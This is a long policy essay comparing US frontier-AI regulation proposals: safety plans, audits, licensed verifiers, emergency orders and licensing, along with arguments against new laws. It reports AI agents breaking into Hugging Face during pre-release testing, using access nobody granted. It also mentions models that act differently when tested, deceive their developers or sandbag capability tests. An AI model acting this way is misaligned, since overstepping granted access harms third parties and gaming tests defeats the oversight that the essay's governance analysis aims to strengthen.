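Dario Amodei's June 2026 essay, "Policy on the AI Exponential", is the fullest argument for outside checks made by the head of a company that would have to undergo them. Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required disclosure, hoping the evidence would help lawmakers write better rules later. The cyberattack abilities of its Mythos model convinced Amodei that it was time for binding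 rules.

He compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and proposed regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks, or reverse its release, but would need safeguards against political favoritism. He added that AI might later resemble weaponizable nuclear material, which would call for stricter rules.

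The comparison with aviation is useful partly because the FAA has failed. It let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and grounded the plane in 2019 only after two crashes had killed 346 people. An inspector who relies on the manufacturer's engineers may miss what they miss. AI inspectors also have a harder job, because an AI model, unlike an airplane, may behave differently when it detects a test.

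### Safety plans and the companies they cover

The mildest duty is to publish a safety plan and follow it. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect model weights, and to publish their risk assessments when they release a model. Each company chooses its own tests and limits, but the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company breaks its own rules. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 work in much the same way, but allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. All three measures are weak when a company's plan is vague, because the company then has few specific commitments to violate.

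The July version of the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would reduce that problem. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for the plans within 180 days of enactment, and large developers would have a year from enactment to publish a plan. A violation could cost up to $1 million for each day it continued.

The July bill has three tiers. Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and report incidents. A "large" developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It needs a safety plan, a yearly audit and an entry in a public register. A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, and must accept continuing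 scrutiny by a licensed verifier.

A company must pass both the revenue and the spending figure, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. Congress could fix this by requiring only one of the two. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's own framework already does this by covering developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

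The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. This protects smaller companies, but as algorithms improve, models trained with less compute will become more dangerous, and the under secretary couldn't lower the thresholds to cover them. The bill counts the compute that a developer uses to train an existing model further, which closes a loophole that Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023.

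### Incident reports

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours. The state definitions mostly require actual harm, so California did not receive a mandatory report on the Hugging Face attack.

Only one of the July bill's four categories of incident requires harm, as *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out. The other three are unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and deception by a model that gets around its developer's controls and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the June draft. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control, if the model involved was above the compute threshold. But the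 bill does not define "loss of control", and a company might argue that it kept control of any system it could still switch off.

The July bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the state laws also require a single incident, but the June draft did not. By restoring this condition, the sponsors may have excluded harm that builds up gradually. A model that stole $20 million from each of 100 banks in separate attacks would cause $2 billion in damage but might still fall outside the definition.

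### Audits

An auditor can check whether a company followed its safety plan or whether the plan was good enough. The first is easier because the auditor only has to compare the company's conduct with a document. Illinois will require a yearly audit by an independent third party, and the July bill would require every large developer to have one. The auditor would get access to records, staff and systems, although the developer could restrict note-taking and insist that the auditor work on its premises. The auditor and developer could not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

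For very large developers, the bill adds an independent verification organization, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to judge whether the plan and the safeguards are adequate. The verifier sends a report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company cannot negotiate the wording first. The company has 14 days to explain what it will do about any faults, and the verifier has another seven days to judge whether the response is enough.

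The department would have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. In return, the bill shields verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of willful misconduct, so the threat of losing the license is their main incentive to work carefully. That incentive is strong for a firm with only a few possible clients.

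The standard that verifiers apply is weaker than it sounds, because safeguards count as "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. The bill sets no maximum risk, so a model with large enough expected benefits could pass while posing a danger that no regulator would accept from an airline. The verifier's advice is not binding in itself. The bill penalizes a company that fails to answer a report, but leaves to later rules when a company must correct a fault.

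The revised version Lori Trahan published in November keeps the verifiers and the government's power to block a model, and adds audits of recursive self-improvement. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three current bills and say it sets no binding federal safety standards.

### Off switches and emergency orders

*How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down covered systems. The bill has sponsors from both parties. But a shutdown switch helps only if somebody notices the problem, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach. Developers also cannot switch off copies that thieves have stolen or users have downloaded.

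An off switch is more useful if someone outside the company can order its use. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order would also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

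This would be the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The rule seems to respond to episodes like the one in June 2026, when officials used export controls to force Anthropic's models offline. A company would get written reasons, a hearing and eventually court review. But officials might still get around the rule by giving a different reason, such as ordinary export policy.

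### Binding standards and approval before release

An emergency-order system lets a company release a model unless the government intervenes, while a licensing system requires the company to get government approval first. If officials are slow, short of staff or reluctant to act, a company can still release its model under the first system but must wait under the second.

Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which an advanced model needs approval before release, based on tests by independent verification organizations. They see this as formalizing what the Trump administration already does case by case. A published licensing process would at least let companies know the rules in advance, which they could not in June. But a cautious or overworked regulator could hold up a harmless model, and companies would have good reason to court whoever grants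 the approvals.

The SAFE AI Act would place federal evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the public or the companies' own employees began using them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A company could not defend itself simply by pointing out that nobody had told the model to attack.

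Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents the bill as a minimum that states may exceed. Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself". Her Republican cosponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, said more mildly that companies ought to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Though the two have different instincts about regulation, neither thinks a company's own word is enough.

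Two Senate efforts also go beyond disclosure. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 would set up a testing program in the Energy Department that includes simulated attacks and, where necessary, classified tests. According to the security firm ObjectSecurity, developers could not deploy a covered system without meeting the program's obligations, and violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day. Developers would mainly have to take part and hand over information, so a poor test result would not automatically block a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care, which would let courts hold companies responsible for failing to take reasonable precautions. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

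### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

The strictest part of the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to set and respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on capabilities would address people's worries most directly but is the hardest to enforce. Regulators would need a measure of capability that companies could not manipulate, but a developer could train a model to do badly on whichever test counted. A limit on compute is easier to check, but researchers can make more capable models with the same compute by improving their algorithms. A third option is a waiting period between models, as in Amodei's November outline. An inspector inside the company could check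 a date much more easily than a rate of progress.

A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only collect evidence. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. The bill, a direct response to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, would not slow anyone down, but a regulator would need this information to set a sensible limit.

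### What the companies propose

Anthropic turned Amodei's June proposals into a draft bill, which Politico published in October. The draft is weaker than his essay. Baker Botts reports that covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them regularly and have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

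To stop a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Amodei's essay also listed automated research among the dangers that could justify blocking a model, but the draft omits it. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

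Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported. They objected that evaluators would need no license and that the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophe in court. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, which addressed only one of the complaints. Involving a judge has a decent argument behind it, since an administration could use a power to block models against a company it disliked, and Anthropic's own models had just been forced offline. But a judge could review an order shortly after the government issued it, as in the FRONTIER Act, so that the public would not bear the risk in the meantime. The waiting period in Amodei's November outline suggests that the company has since moved toward stricter rules.

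The industry-wide standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July has a rough precedent in the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that American brokerage firms fund and a federal agency supervises. Such a body could hire quickly and pay better than the government, but without a law requiring membership, a developer could stay out.

### The proposals compared

| Law or proposal | Who is covered | Who tests | Who can block a model | Effect on state law | Start |
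|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Models above 10^26 operations; strictest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer | Nobody | None | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | The developer | Nobody | None | January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | The developer, with yearly outside audits | Nobody | Bars city rules | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
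| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for richer developers | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Secretary of commerce, by emergency order | July version overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incidents; revised version keeps stronger ones | July version: emergency orders at once, plans and audits within a year, verifiers later |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models from companies with high AI revenue or research spending | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides some laws | Private draft, under revision |
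| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Licensed verifiers | The regulator, by withholding approval | Keeps stronger laws | Needs a new regulator first |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | Secretary of commerce | Keeps stronger laws | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

### A dangerous finding before release

Suppose an evaluator finds, a week before a model's release, that the model gives serious help with making a biological weapon, including help unavailable from published sources. A careful company would delay the release and add safeguards even if the law did not require it. The law matters if the company disputes the finding or fears that a rival will launch first.

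Under SB 53, the company would have to follow its own safety plan and publish its risk assessments at release. The finding would probably not count as a reportable incident, because it came from a test and nobody has been hurt. If the plan forbade release and the company went ahead, the state attorney general could sue for a penalty, but no state official could stop the launch. The New York and Illinois laws would also leave the launch decision to the company, though from 2028 an auditor in Illinois might discover the violation afterward.

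Under the July FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier, or a subcontractor working for one, would have to inform the secretary of commerce within 72 hours if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but an evaluator the company had hired separately would not. A developer below the "very large" tier would not need a licensed verifier, so a dangerous finding might not be reported outside the company before release.

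The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. A risk could therefore be imminent before any terrorist has a finished weapon, and a model about to go on sale could well meet that test. The company's best defense would be that the model only repeats information available elsewhere, because the definition excludes such cases.

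The secretary could then issue a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but immediately if there was no time. The order would take effect when the company received it and last up to 45 days. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. If both used all their time, the secretary would have five days left to replace the provisional order with a final one. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it as long as the danger remained. Except on constitutional grounds, the company could go to court only after the final order was issued.

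This procedure is quick and favors safety once it begins. But the secretary does not have to issue an order, and the company may release the model until one arrives. The revised bill would at least let states add stricter rules of their own.

Anthropic's draft would also require registered evaluators to notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to persuade a judge, who can issue an emergency order within a day but would have to weigh disputed evidence about virology against a company's claim that every week of delay costs it millions.

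Under the MONITOR Act, the company could not release the model without the regulator's approval, so nobody would have to step in to stop it. The regulator would read the verifier's report and refuse approval or ask for changes. The plan would fail only if the regulator approved the model anyway.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. A government evaluator would make the finding, so officials would know of it immediately, before the company's own staff began to use the model. This matters because an employee could misuse the model, or an intruder could steal it, before any public release. The model would fail the government's standard, the secretary could block it, and the company would be liable if it went ahead and the model attacked somebody. During the first 18 months, though, the secretary would have an emergency power but few evaluators to advise on when to use it.

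### Too weak?

People who want a ban object that inspection cannot make an uncontrollable system safe, especially one that can tell when it is being tested. This is a serious objection to relying on audits alone for superintelligence, but a much weaker one for current models, because evaluators can measure reasonably well how much these models help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Some experts who fear the worst support these checks as a start. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long argued that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, called the July FRONTIER Act a "positive step", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). Charlie Bullock, who had judged the June draft harmful on balance, called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". His comment appears in the Office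 of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise that leaves out the bill's opponents. Several contributors, including Bullock, still wanted changes.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment made the best argument for starting with audits. He thought outside evaluation would quickly build expertise, so the government would not have to improvise in a crisis, and would show what companies were doing with unreleased models. A government that already had inspectors could impose a stricter rule later. The FRONTIER Act's weak standard and one-way thresholds are still faults, but Congress could correct both without changing the rest of the bill.

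### Too slow to start?

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay its biggest problem. The FRONTIER Act's earliest deadline for hiring a verifier would probably also fall about 18 months after enactment. The department would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and a very large developer would have a year to hire one after the department licensed the first verifier able to do the work.

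Sponsors can reply that agencies need time to publish draft rules, consider comments and hire staff, and that hasty rules are easier to overturn in court. Both bills also provide emergency powers long before their other provisions take effect. But some duties don't require new agency rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised outside evaluators employee-level access, and six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. Congress could make those promises binding immediately and leave the difficult technical standards for later.

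The delay also affected the states, because the July bill would have immediately barred them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure, audits and incident reporting. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's revision would spare more protective state laws. This removes most of the danger of a gap before federal rules are ready. Someone would still have to decide which law was more protective when, for example, a state allowed more time for reports but covered more incidents.

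### Too few qualified auditors?

The most practical objection is that almost nobody knows how to do this work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules and found that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. The same difficulty applies to every proposal that asks a tester to decide whether a model is safe enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire a verifier begins only after the department has licensed one, so it would never begin if no applicant qualified.

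Keeping verifiers independent would also be difficult. Most people with the right skills have worked for the companies they would be inspecting, or hope to. Developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as companies do with their auditors. Arthur Andersen audited Enron and earned millions from it as a consultant before Enron collapsed in 2001. To guard against such conflicts of interest, the July bill would require verifiers to disclose their funding and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report every year on whether they remain independent of the industry.

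Andrew Freedman, whose organization Fathom promotes independent verification, argues that competition among verifiers would produce better methods than fixed rules could. He may be right about testing techniques, but competition could also reward the verifier easiest to please, so the threat of losing a license would have to be credible.

The shortage may be less severe than it sounds, because few companies are large enough to need a verifier. Even if the number of models above the 10^26 threshold is several times the public estimate of three, a few good teams could cover them. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would avoid the conflict of interest over fees, but the government would have to recruit from the same small group of experts. The $20 million a year that the House bill authorizes for all of CAISI would not pay for many of them.

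## The case against new AI laws now

Supporters of outside checks admit that tests are unreliable and auditors scarce, and some people conclude, for different reasons, that Congress should not legislate yet. President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson would rather rely on the companies, investors and business groups worry about costs, and some lawyers think existing law already covers most of what is needed. Two Princeton computer scientists doubt that AI will change the world as quickly as the appeals suggest. Few of these skeptics oppose every rule. Johnson said in September that "we have to put up some guardrails" (Phifer 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

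### Leave it to the companies

On September 13, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Johnson said that Congress should resist an "emergency moratorium" and that companies could halt their own work at any time. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had a solution", but that the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be. This is his best argument, because Congress has to choose among specific measures such as audits, licenses and speed limits, and a hurried choice might be a bad one.

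Trump argued much less carefully. He posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", The Straits Times reported, and he called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Newsday's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that he also said he was not downplaying the risks, but thought AI would do more good than bad. On September 29, a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, and Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

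Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a better argument, that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. He noted that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same (The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*). Companies do lose customers when their products go wrong. But Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, argues that AI developers still invest too little in safety because they are under pressure to outpace competitors and unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm they cause. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the second problem, since Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer and could not punish it by leaving.

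Some of the companies agree with Kolt. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face told members of the House Science Committee that they were willing to adopt their own safeguards, but that nobody could guarantee that every firm would behave responsibly without common oversight. EuroZprávy.cz's *Žádná regulace AI nebude*, a Czech report that draws on CNN, describes the meeting. Amodei also wrote on November 30 that only a law would get everyone to comply, UA.News reported.

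Johnson's Republican colleague Rich McCormick also doubted that Congress was qualified to write the rules, saying that many members were too old to turn on a mobile phone without an aide. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, answered that Congress regulates aviation and medicine although few members have a degree in either. Lieu is right about how such laws work, since Congress sets the duties and leaves the technical details to an agency. Its members can do that without knowing how to test a model, as long as they know what they want the regulator to achieve.

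On September 29, Senator Ted Cruz blocked Senator Mark Warner's request to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can stop. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards, and required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz said that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, that he wanted a role for "independent judges", and that Congress should not legislate hastily. He had a point about procedure, because the bill did not yet have a number. But as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, he is better placed than almost anyone to give such a bill a proper hearing.

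### What new rules cost

Much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed. A safety program that costs $2 million a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.02% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. Critics therefore suspect that the largest developers welcome rules because they protect them from smaller rivals.

This argument is weak against the frontier bills, which place their heaviest duties on companies with very large budgets. Saxena notes that firms that only use other companies' AI tools would face the lightest requirements under the FRONTIER Act. The argument is stronger against laws on the use of AI. Colorado's 2024 AI Act regulated automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, so it applied to ordinary businesses. The argument also has some merit when rules discourage companies from publishing model weights, because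 many small firms build their products on models they can download for free.

Delay can also cause harm. If a new model would help doctors save 1,000 lives a year, holding it back for three months would lead to about 250 preventable deaths. Economists have long made this complaint about drug regulation. Patients who die waiting for a good drug can't be identified the way victims of a bad one can, so regulators have more reason to fear approving too much than too little.

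But nobody knows how large these benefits will be, and they also depend on safety. RAND, a research organization, argues that the value of AI will depend on how much of the benefit remains after accidents, misuse and wider disruption. A cautious review that prevented a disaster might also prevent the public backlash that would have followed. Such a backlash can be expensive for an industry, as it was for nuclear power.

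### One national standard

Calls to preempt state AI laws often appear alongside calls to wait, but the best advocates of preemption want Congress to act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June and defended it in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They argued that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all 50, so people's protection should not depend on where they live, and developers should not have to deal with dozens of legal regimes. Under the draft, state attorneys general could have chosen to receive incident reports and help enforce the federal rules.

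There is also a democratic argument for a national standard. Developers will rarely build a separate model for California, so its legislature in effect makes rules for people in Texas and Ohio, who cannot vote for its members.

The draft's three-year limit would have applied to state rules on how companies build models. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would have stayed in force. Trahan's office named two California laws that the draft would have affected, one requiring summaries of training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content. Even so, some industry groups also opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

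The states and their allies reply that Washington has tried to clear away state laws without replacing them. After the Senate voted 99–1 against a freeze on state laws, the administration turned to an executive order and then to the Federal Trade Commission. On July 1 the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. Broadband Breakfast reported that Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws this way. His argument about the president is strong, because preemption normally has to come from Congress.

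Pressure can weaken a law without a court ruling, however. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act, and in May, before any judge had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement based mostly on giving people notice. Supporters of preemption can cite the rewrite as evidence that the original was unworkable, while Butler's group complains that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements.

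Trahan has since moved most of the way toward the states' position. Her November revision leaves stronger state laws in place, which gives up the uniformity that business groups wanted most.

### Who pays for the campaigns

A single national standard was also the main demand of the biggest AI campaign fund in the 2026 elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums but cannot coordinate their spending with candidates, spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* gives the totals they had raised by late September.

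| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards and more government oversight |
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |

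Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave money to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that it not be spent on elections. That condition has limited effect, because a gift that covers a group's other work frees up its other money for campaigns. Donors to both networks also have a lot at stake. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies, and Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion in its stock listing on November 19, can easily afford to comply with the rules it supports.

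The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on the Manhattan congressional race of Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters wanted less regulation. Since the losing side spent more, it is also poor evidence that money decides elections.

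By autumn, the networks had become more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and blamed public anger about AI and data centers. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, where it could hardly affect the results but could win the gratitude of people who would soon vote on AI bills. Its candidates included Obernolte, whom it backed in his June primary (Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*). He had been trying to limit state laws for months before that, so the money probably did not change his mind. It more likely helps keep people who already hold such views in Congress.

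### Laws that already apply

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, defends what he calls "permissionless innovation". He thinks the government should enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards, according to *Radical Optionality*, an essay from LawAI, a legal research institute. Swindling someone with a cloned voice is already fraud. A company that sells a defective product may owe damages whether or not the product contains AI, and consumer law forbids lying about what a chatbot can do. In November the Justice Department set up a task force on criminal misuse of advanced AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*.

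A hiring case shows existing law working well. In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose recruitment software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled for $365,000 the next year. The commission relied on a 1967 age discrimination law, and it made no difference that software had rejected the applicants.

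The case was easy because the software followed an explicit rule about age. A model that learns from past hiring decisions may reject older people without any such rule, and the applicants may never find out why. Lawyers usually challenge this kind of bias as "disparate impact", meaning that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which weakens the protection that existing law gives these applicants.

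Existing law is much harder to apply to the attack on Hugging Face. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally break into computers, but nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the break-in, and prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but it would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and courts have no settled standard for containing AI agents. Like California's lawsuit, these remedies come after the damage. No federal law required OpenAI to test its containment beforehand or to tell the government if the containment failed.

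Lawmakers from both parties now see liability as a gap in the law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, plans a liability bill, and Democrats want clearer rules on when companies are responsible for harm their products cause.

Thierer's allies could answer that Congress should fill such gaps when they appear, as it did in 2025 with the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images. This approach makes sense for harms that are frequent and individually limited, because lawmakers can learn from early cases what to forbid, but it would be terrible for an engineered pandemic. How much that matters depends on how likely such a disaster is and how soon it could happen.

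### "AI as Normal Technology"

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think lawmakers have more time than the appeals suggest. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world. They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the still slower process of people and organizations changing how they work. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

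Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that the risks come mainly from the use of AI rather than its development, so the same delays give society time to adapt. They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, email filters and secure browsers protect against phishing better than trying to stop a model from writing persuasive messages, which honest people also need. They favor screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps protect against biological weapons whether or not the attacker used AI.

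They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because they think it would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society badly prepared when the technology spread anyway. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster by pursuing goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk because research may yet show that the true risk is zero. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people reject.

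Opponents of regulation can use only part of the essay's argument. The essay calls measures that improve transparency "unconditionally helpful", and its authors also support audits and legal protection for safety researchers. On these points they are closer to the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act than to Johnson.

In May 2026 they returned to the subject in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. An intervention is extraordinary, they wrote, to the extent that it:

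1. acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm;
2. restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
3. bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency or executive power.

The more of these features a measure has, the more justification it needs. The export controls that forced Anthropic's models offline a month later had all three. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would act on anticipated harm, but under a power Congress had granted. A rule requiring developers to contain their own agents has only the first, because developers are directly responsible for their agents and, after July, the harm was no longer merely anticipated.

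Narayanan and Kapoor also estimated that models with published weights trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restrictions could gain only that much time. They thought voluntary testing before release could give defenders a head start during those months. They admitted that resilience has a political weakness, because it requires money and cooperation from many agencies, which the federal government has been bad at providing.

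Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their position since. In July 2026, Narayanan repeated in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that AI's effects, good and bad, would take decades, not months or years. In August, the pair published early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, according to the list of their recent work in *At a glance*. If that limit lasts, recursive self-improvement is further away than Amodei fears.

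Their most detailed critics belong to the AI Futures Project, a group known for forecasting very rapid progress. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. More importantly, the first users of advanced AI are the companies that build it. They know how to use it, face few rules and can use each model to develop the next. This is the best objection to the essay, because slow adoption in hospitals and courts does not slow these companies.

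The Hugging Face attack offers some evidence for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks long before anyone gave it access to important ones. But OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them, during a test before the model's release. So the danger came from development, where Narayanan and Kapoor had expected little of it. Still, the remedy they recommend, better defenses, might have stopped the agents at Hugging Face whatever their motives.

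Others agree that AI is a normal technology but reject the conclusion that it therefore needs little law. *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, a talk by Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, points out that when railroads controlled 90% of coal transport, the states and Congress regulated their prices. He would apply the same kind of rules to the few companies that dominate cloud computing. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* dismisses most talk of extinction but concludes that governments must deal with real risks from criminals, hostile states and badly controlled AI agents.

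### Acting too early, and too late

Narayanan and Kapoor draw their main warning against early restrictions from the 1990s, when the US government feared that encryption would help criminals hide their communications. It restricted exports of strong encryption software, proposed giving the authorities built-in access, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

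To satisfy the export rules, American companies had shipped deliberately weakened encryption abroad, and many websites and browsers went on supporting it after the government relaxed the rules. In 2015, some 15 years later, researchers showed that an attacker could trick a modern browser into using the weak version and then break it. The rules were meant to protect security but were still undermining it. This example is a strong argument against banning the publication of model weights or forcing companies to weaken their products. It is a much weaker argument against audits or incident reports, which would not have stopped anyone from using strong encryption.

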